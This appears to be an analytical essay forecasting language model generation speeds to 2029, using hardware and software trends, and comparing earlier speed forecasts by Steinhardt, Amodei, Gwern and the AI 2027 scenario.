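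That gives about 710 tokens a second, or 134 times the speed of silent reading, up from 19 times now. This is an upper estimate, because the 1.7-fold yearly gain from smaller models is itself an upper estimate. If that gain is only 1.3-fold, the speed reaches about 320 tokens a second. Small models have not caught up at recalling obscure facts, so work that depends on such facts gets only the hardware gain, and the speed reaches about 145 tokens a second.

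A customer who also moves from GPUs to special chips gets a further one-time speedup. At the low end this is sevenfold, which would raise 710 tokens a second to about 5,000. If models of equal ability shrink threefold a year, the 2029 model will have one twenty-seventh of Fable's weights. Anthropic doesn't publish Fable's size, but a model with a trillion weights would shrink to 37 billion. Groq's LPX rack already runs a model with 31 billion weights at 3,431 tokens a second, one request at a time, and hardware that gets 20% faster each year would raise that to 5,900 by 2029. So 5,000 tokens a second is possible for a lone user but optimistic for a busy service.

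The speed of the newest flagship at standard service has grown 1.2 to 2 times a year, and even the lower rate may not last. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. *What will GPT 2030 look like* assumes that the number of weights grows with the square root of training compute, which would be 2.2 times a year. By the inverse-square-root rule, each year's model would then run at two thirds of the speed of the last, and new GPUs would raise that speed by only 12%. On these trends alone, flagships would lose a quarter of their speed every year.

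Language models have become faster, so better software, sparser models and similar improvements must have contributed a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.7 a year. Developers can't repeat all of these improvements, since they can switch to 4-bit weights only once, for example. A reasonable range for the next three years runs from no growth to a doubling every year, which would put speeds between 103 and 820 tokens a second at the end of that period. The lower half looks more likely, because the upper end would require the fastest software gains so far to continue.

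The choice of starting model can change a forecast as much as a year of growth. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model, released two months before Fable 5.2, at 62 tokens a second. A forecast starting from Fable 5.1 would end 40% lower than one starting from Fable 5.2. Anthropic's Opus line instead slowed during 2026, from 68 tokens a second for Opus 4.6 to 52.8 for Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

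Task time also depends on how much a model writes. Fable 5.2 writes 1.7 times as fast as Fable 5.1, but it produced 275 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, compared with 110 million for Fable 5.1. If the two runs used comparable settings, Fable 5.2 spent about 1.5 times as long writing.

OpenAI's models show the opposite. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. Astra also scored higher, at 72.6% compared with 65.7%. Output speed can explain only part of the time difference, since Astra writes at most about 30% faster. A user can also save time by asking for less reasoning. Artificial Analysis timed Astra at 19.2 minutes per task at maximum effort and 9.4 minutes one setting lower, while its index score fell only from 57 to 55.

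Amdahl's law converts these changes into task time. In developers' everyday coding, generation takes about 41% of a request's time. If ability stays fixed and tools don't improve, output that is 1.4 to 6.9 times as fast makes the whole request 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast. Requests to a flagship model could even take longer. If tokens per task double every year, as answer length did between 2023 and 2025, and output speed doesn't grow, a request takes almost four times as long after three years. If output speed doubles every year and tokens per task stay the same, the request is 1.6 times as fast after three years.

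| Quantity | Change by late 2029 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output speed at Fable 5.2's ability, on GPUs | 1.4 to 6.9 times as fast | 145 to 710 tokens a second |
| Output speed of the newest flagship, standard service | 1 to 8 times as fast | 103 to 820 tokens a second |
| 60-minute coding request, fixed ability | 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast | 39 to 53 minutes |
| 60-minute coding request, newest flagship | 0.26 to 1.6 times as fast | 38 minutes to almost 4 hours |

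The last row doesn't allow for the harder work that a better model can do in the time.

### Gains that forecasters count twice

Multiplying the 6.9-fold gain over three years by 3 for speculative decoding and by 1.6 for rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits, for a total of 33-fold, would count some of the improvement twice. The 1.7 a year already includes part of both gains. The starting speed probably includes them too, since Epoch AI thinks it likely that most major providers already use speculative decoding.

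Another mistake is to multiply the historical growth of flagship speed by the hardware gain. The historical figure already includes the net effect of new GPUs, better software and larger models. A forecaster should either extend this net trend or build the estimate from its parts, and can use the other method as a check.

The largest error would be to multiply GPT-5.6 Sol's 750 tokens a second by seven to account for special chips, because that speed already depends on them.

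### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

Jacob Steinhardt made the most explicit early forecast in 2023. He expected "GPT2030", a hypothetical model of 2030, to process words 5 times as fast as a person thinks, assuming that people think at 380 words a minute. He gave a 50% chance that the ratio would fall between 0.5 and 20.

On that baseline, GPT-6 Astra at 45 tokens a second has a ratio of 5.3, and Fable 5.2 has one of 12. Standard services reached his median about four years early and are still inside his range. He set the median at 5 partly because he expected further speed to bring diminishing practical benefits. That makes sense for a chatbot whose user reads every word, but agents and long reasoning have since given customers a reason to pay for text that nobody reads.

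The human baseline of 380 words a minute is uncertain. Korba, whose paper Steinhardt cites for that figure, found that people think in flashes of words. Expanding those flashes into full sentences gives about 4,200 words a minute. Fable 5.2 writes about 4,600, which is only about 10% faster. Steinhardt chose 380 because most of the other human rates he looked at also fell between 300 and 400.

He had little data. In his April 2023 tests, GPT-4 ran at 370 words a minute and GPT-3.5 at 1,200. He also found that making a model k times as large slowed it by a factor of about k<sup>0.6</sup>, close to the square-root rule. Speeds measured at launch can also mislead. A commenter on *What will GPT 2030 look like* reported that a later version of GPT-4 ran at about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after release but only 1,200 later.

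Steinhardt also forecast that a developer could raise the ratio from 5 to 125. By his rule, cutting total output by a factor of k makes each copy k<sup>2</sup> times as fast, so a fivefold cut makes each copy 25 times as fast. Real systems lose much more output for a given gain in speed. In the test by Shan and colleagues, a tenfold gain in speed cut output by a factor of about 30, compared with 3.2 under the rule. The rule leaves out the minimum delay of every exchange between GPUs.

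His figure of 125 has still come closer than that failure suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips has a ratio of 89 at its advertised peak speed and about 44 at the average speed implied by Cerebras's own timing. Those speeds come from different hardware, whereas he had expected developers to spread the model over more GPUs.

### Amodei and Gwern

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a wider range in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which describes a future AI that absorbs information and acts at 10 to 100 times human speed. According to a footnote, this was roughly the speed of AI systems at the time, which could write a page in about 20 seconds, though people often quote the range as a prediction of faster models. The footnote adds that larger models had made AI systems slower and better chips had made them faster, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

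If Amodei's estimate is read as a forecast that speed would stay about the same, it has held up fairly well for standard services. Writing a 500-word page in 20 seconds means producing about 33 tokens a second. Astra now writes a page of that length in 15 seconds and Fable 5.2 in 6.5, not counting reasoning. They are 34 and 77 times as fast as a person writing one word a second, which is within his range. GPT-5.6 Sol's fast tier is far above it, averaging roughly 280 times as fast. Amodei kept the range unchanged in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

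In an online discussion of Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objected that Amodei seemed to assume AI would stay at a million copies, perhaps 100 times as fast as people, for five to ten years. The commenter expected systems to become radically smarter, faster and more numerous. The objection is fair if AI is improving its own hardware, since Amodei gives no reason for speed to stop at 100 times the human rate. It is less convincing for the next few years, because flagship models have so far both gained and lost speed.

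In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern asks how fast a model could become if developers cared only about speed. His example is a programming task that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Cerebras chips finished in 1,500 ms, writing 1,500 tokens a second. He wouldn't be surprised if developers could cut that time to about 10 ms, which would be 150 times faster.

Many of his methods reduce the amount of work without changing the token rate. Developers could design a programming language that expresses a program in a few tokens, or train a model to reason in a few forward passes instead of pages of text. They could run several short attempts in parallel and keep the best, or prepare replies to a user's likely answers before the user types. Other methods change the chip, such as raising its clock speed, cooling it more strongly, or wiring the weights permanently into the circuit.

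Gwern gives no dates, so nobody can score this as a forecast, but companies have since tried two of the methods. Cerebras doubled its chip's clock speed, and Taalas wired a model into a chip that generates 17,000 tokens a second. If generation took the whole 1,500 ms, the program was about 2,250 tokens long, and the Taalas chip would generate that many in 130 ms. Its model has only 8 billion weights, so it may well write a worse program. Reaching 10 ms with the same number of tokens would require 225,000 tokens a second, far beyond any measured speed. The rest of the gain would therefore have to come mostly from shorter programs and less reasoning.

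### The speeds in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain that automates its own research. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model at 30 times human speed in March 2027 and 300,000 copies of a better model at 50 times human speed in September. In the compute supplement, Dean forecasts average speeds of 230 to 430 tokens a second over the year, which he describes as about 20 times human thinking speed. His summary, however, gives a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

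On Dean's baseline, 50 times human speed is 667 tokens a second. The table puts all the figures in the same units.

| Where the figure appears | Date in 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Ratio to human thinking | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's table | First quarter | 300,000 | 230 | 17 | 69 million |
| Scenario | March | 200,000 | 400 | 30 | 80 million |
| Dean's table | Third quarter | 500,000 | 360 | 27 | 180 million |
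| Scenario | September | 300,000 | 667 | 50 | 200 million |
| Dean's table | Fourth quarter | 600,000 | 430 | 32 | 258 million |
| Dean's summary | End of year | 1,000,000 | 667 | 50 | 667 million |

The scenario and Dean's table agree quite well on total output, but in the scenario OpenBrain runs fewer, faster copies on the same hardware. The summary, however, gives 2.6 times the output of the fourth-quarter row for the same share of the company's compute. Speculative decoding might explain some of the gap, because Dean labels his speeds as forward passes in one table and as tokens in another, but he doesn't give this as a reason. The range of 230 to 430 is better to quote because he shows how he derives it.

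The next table compares the forecasts with speeds in late 2026. The range for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from its implied average to its advertised peak.

| Forecast | Human baseline, words per minute | Forecast ratio | Standard flagships | GPT-5.6 Sol, fast tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, for 2030 | 380 | 5 (0.5 to 20) | 5 to 12 | 44 to 89 |
| Amodei, no date | 60 (he names none) | 10 to 100 | 34 to 77 | 280 to 560 |
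| Dean, for 2027 | 600 | 17 to 32 | 3 to 8 | 28 to 56 |
| AI 2027, for 2027 | 600 | 30 to 50 | 3 to 8 | 28 to 56 |

A commercial flagship therefore reached AI 2027's speeds months before the scenario's dates, though only in a limited preview. No company has reported running hundreds of thousands of copies that fast, and the scenario's models are also much more capable. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a review by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimates that AI progress has run at about 65% of the rate depicted. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the review moves the rapid takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

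Dean's hardware forecasts were too low on bandwidth and too high on memory. He expected a 2027 Cerebras wafer to read 34 petabytes a second and hold 72 GB. The WSE-3 Turbo already reads 43 petabytes a second in 2026 but still holds only 44 GB.

### Adding network delay to the fastest setup

Dean's fastest setup, at 1,350 tokens a second, spreads a model with ten trillion weights over ten specialized chips, each able to read 720 terabytes a second. With ten requests in a batch, each pass reads 5.3 terabytes, which takes 0.74 ms. He assumes the links between chips add no delay, and is fairly confident that communication wouldn't change his results much.

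The model has 250 layers, so the links matter a great deal. Erdil's formula counts four exchanges per layer and gives

250 × 4 × 2 µs × (√10 − 1) = 4.3 ms.

A token then takes about 5.1 ms instead of 0.74, and the speed without speculative decoding falls to just under 200 tokens a second. Ten chips are also too many. By the same formula, the best number is about four, which gives 260 tokens a second. If speculative decoding makes generation two to three times as fast, four chips reach roughly 520 to 780 tokens a second.

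Better engineering can recover part of the loss. In some models, such as Google's PaLM, attention and the feedforward part of each layer run at the same time, which can halve the number of exchanges. The ten chips would then reach about 345 tokens a second. With the very short delays Davies and colleagues assume, they would reach about 540. The speed would stay within 10% of Dean's figure only if each exchange finished in about 80 nanoseconds, less than a quarter of the time Groq's chips need for a single transfer. The calculation leaves out delays inside the chips, which may be considerable because each chip has 60 times the silicon area of an H100.

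Dean's average speeds are more realistic. If speculative decoding yields 3.36 tokens per pass, as in the example with an acceptance rate of 0.8, then generating 230 tokens a second takes only 68 passes a second. That rate is low enough for a single chip to run the whole model without exchanging data with other chips.

The forecast number of copies is harder to reach, because arithmetic becomes the limit. Each token the model checks takes 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, and the model checks about 1.5 tokens for each one it keeps. Dean's budget for the first quarter is equivalent to 400,000 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second if the chips work four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. At the 65% efficiency that Epoch AI measured on real systems, this is enough to run about 150,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, half the number Dean forecasts.

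### Memory supply and demand for tokens

A company can buy faster generation only if it can get the hardware. Dean expected HBM production to grow by a factor of about 1.65 a year through 2027. Manufacturers could roughly double their production lines each year, but taller stacks are harder to make, which reduces annual growth by a factor of 1.2. Each of his specialized chips uses 360 stacks. The 10,000 chips in his plan for late 2027 would need 3.6 million stacks, enough for 450,000 GPUs with eight stacks each.

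Long prompts make the shortage worse. Dean assumes that each copy works with 20,000 tokens of context, which would let one chip hold the caches of 440 requests. At 128,000 tokens, which long coding sessions can reach, the chip could hold only 69.

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the supply of tokens with demand. It estimated how many output tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6 and gave each user at least 35 tokens a second. It estimated demand at current prices to be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

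| Prompt length | Capacity, late 2025 (tokens per second) | Capacity ÷ estimated demand |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 5 to 100 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 1.5 to 30 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 0.13 to 2.5 |

Demand has been growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, so the ratio in the last column falls by a factor of 2.9 every year. With short prompts, a fivefold surplus would last about a year and a half, and a hundredfold surplus a little over four years. With the longest prompts, demand may already exceed supply. Total memory bandwidth is growing slightly faster than capacity, at 4.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI expects this to make little difference because arithmetic becomes the limit in the long run.

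The demand figures are rough. The growth rate of 10 times a year is based on tokens processed by Google and an outside estimate for all providers, neither of which separates small models from large ones. Epoch AI estimated the level of demand partly by extrapolating to programmers worldwide from reports about heavy users, including Apple engineers with an allowance of up to $300 a day. Prices also changed during the period, and people buy more tokens when they are cheaper.

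Smaller models could close much of the gap. If the computing power needed for a fixed level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, capacity at that level grows about tenfold a year (3.4 × 3), as fast as demand. But cheaper tokens also lead to new uses. Epoch AI expects the price of the largest models to rise while everyday users switch to smaller ones.

A hardware shortage tends to keep standard service slow, because a provider that can sell every token has reason to run large batches. Epoch AI's spot checks in May fit this. GPT-5.5 ran at 30 to 35 tokens a second, Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60, all fairly close to the 35 that Epoch AI treats as the minimum users will accept. But Fable 5.2 ran at 103 tokens a second six months later, so a provider can still choose to go faster when hardware is scarce.

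### More copies or faster copies

Steinhardt estimated that the compute used to train GPT2030 could run 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed, each doing a year's work in 2.4 months. The same compute could instead run 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed, each doing a year's work in three days. If each copy does one year's work, the faster option produces a fifth as much in total but finishes 25 times sooner.

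On Dean's own figures, his fastest setup produces only a fifteenth as much in total as running as many copies as possible. The tradeoff is much worse with realistic delays. If the fastest setup's copies reach only 200 tokens a second, the company gives up 99% of its output to make each copy 4.4 times as fast. Few developers would accept that, so they would stop well short of this setup and run larger batches on fewer chips.

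Speed is worth buying when a job's steps depend on each other and waiting for the result is expensive. Fable 5.2 at maximum effort averages 44 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index. If fast mode doubled the total cost and made the whole task 2.5 times as fast, the customer would pay about $60 per hour saved. That is reasonable for an engineer who can't continue without the answer. If a tenfold speed-up multiplied the cost by 30, as in the test by Shan and colleagues, each hour saved would cost about $1,160. Very few tasks would justify that, though repairing a failed payment system or completing a step that holds up an entire research team might.

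Research laboratories may be the most willing to pay for speed, since extra copies help less and less once the obvious ideas have been tried. In AI 2027, 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold, partly because of diminishing returns to more coding. Dean expects companies to value copies and speed about equally in 2027 and to shift towards speed in 2028. Faster thinking has limits in research too, because the 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed still have to wait for experiments. The scenario's researchers use far more computing power for experiments than for running the copies.

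Competition could create a different kind of demand for speed. Gwern points out that a trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades, and that a robot hand with a high-speed camera can beat a person at rock-paper-scissors every time by seeing the move as it forms. In such contests, being slightly faster than the opponent can help more than any number of additional copies. The same may be true for an attacker and a defender in a computer network, in which case each would have a reason to buy more speed whenever the other did.

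Falling hardware prices make speed more affordable. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, or 3.3 times as much after three years. If a company put all of those three years' savings into speed, and speed and cost traded off as they did in the test by Shan and colleagues, it could run each copy of a model about 2.2 times as fast for the same cost per token. It could instead use the savings to run 3.3 times as many copies, or a larger model.
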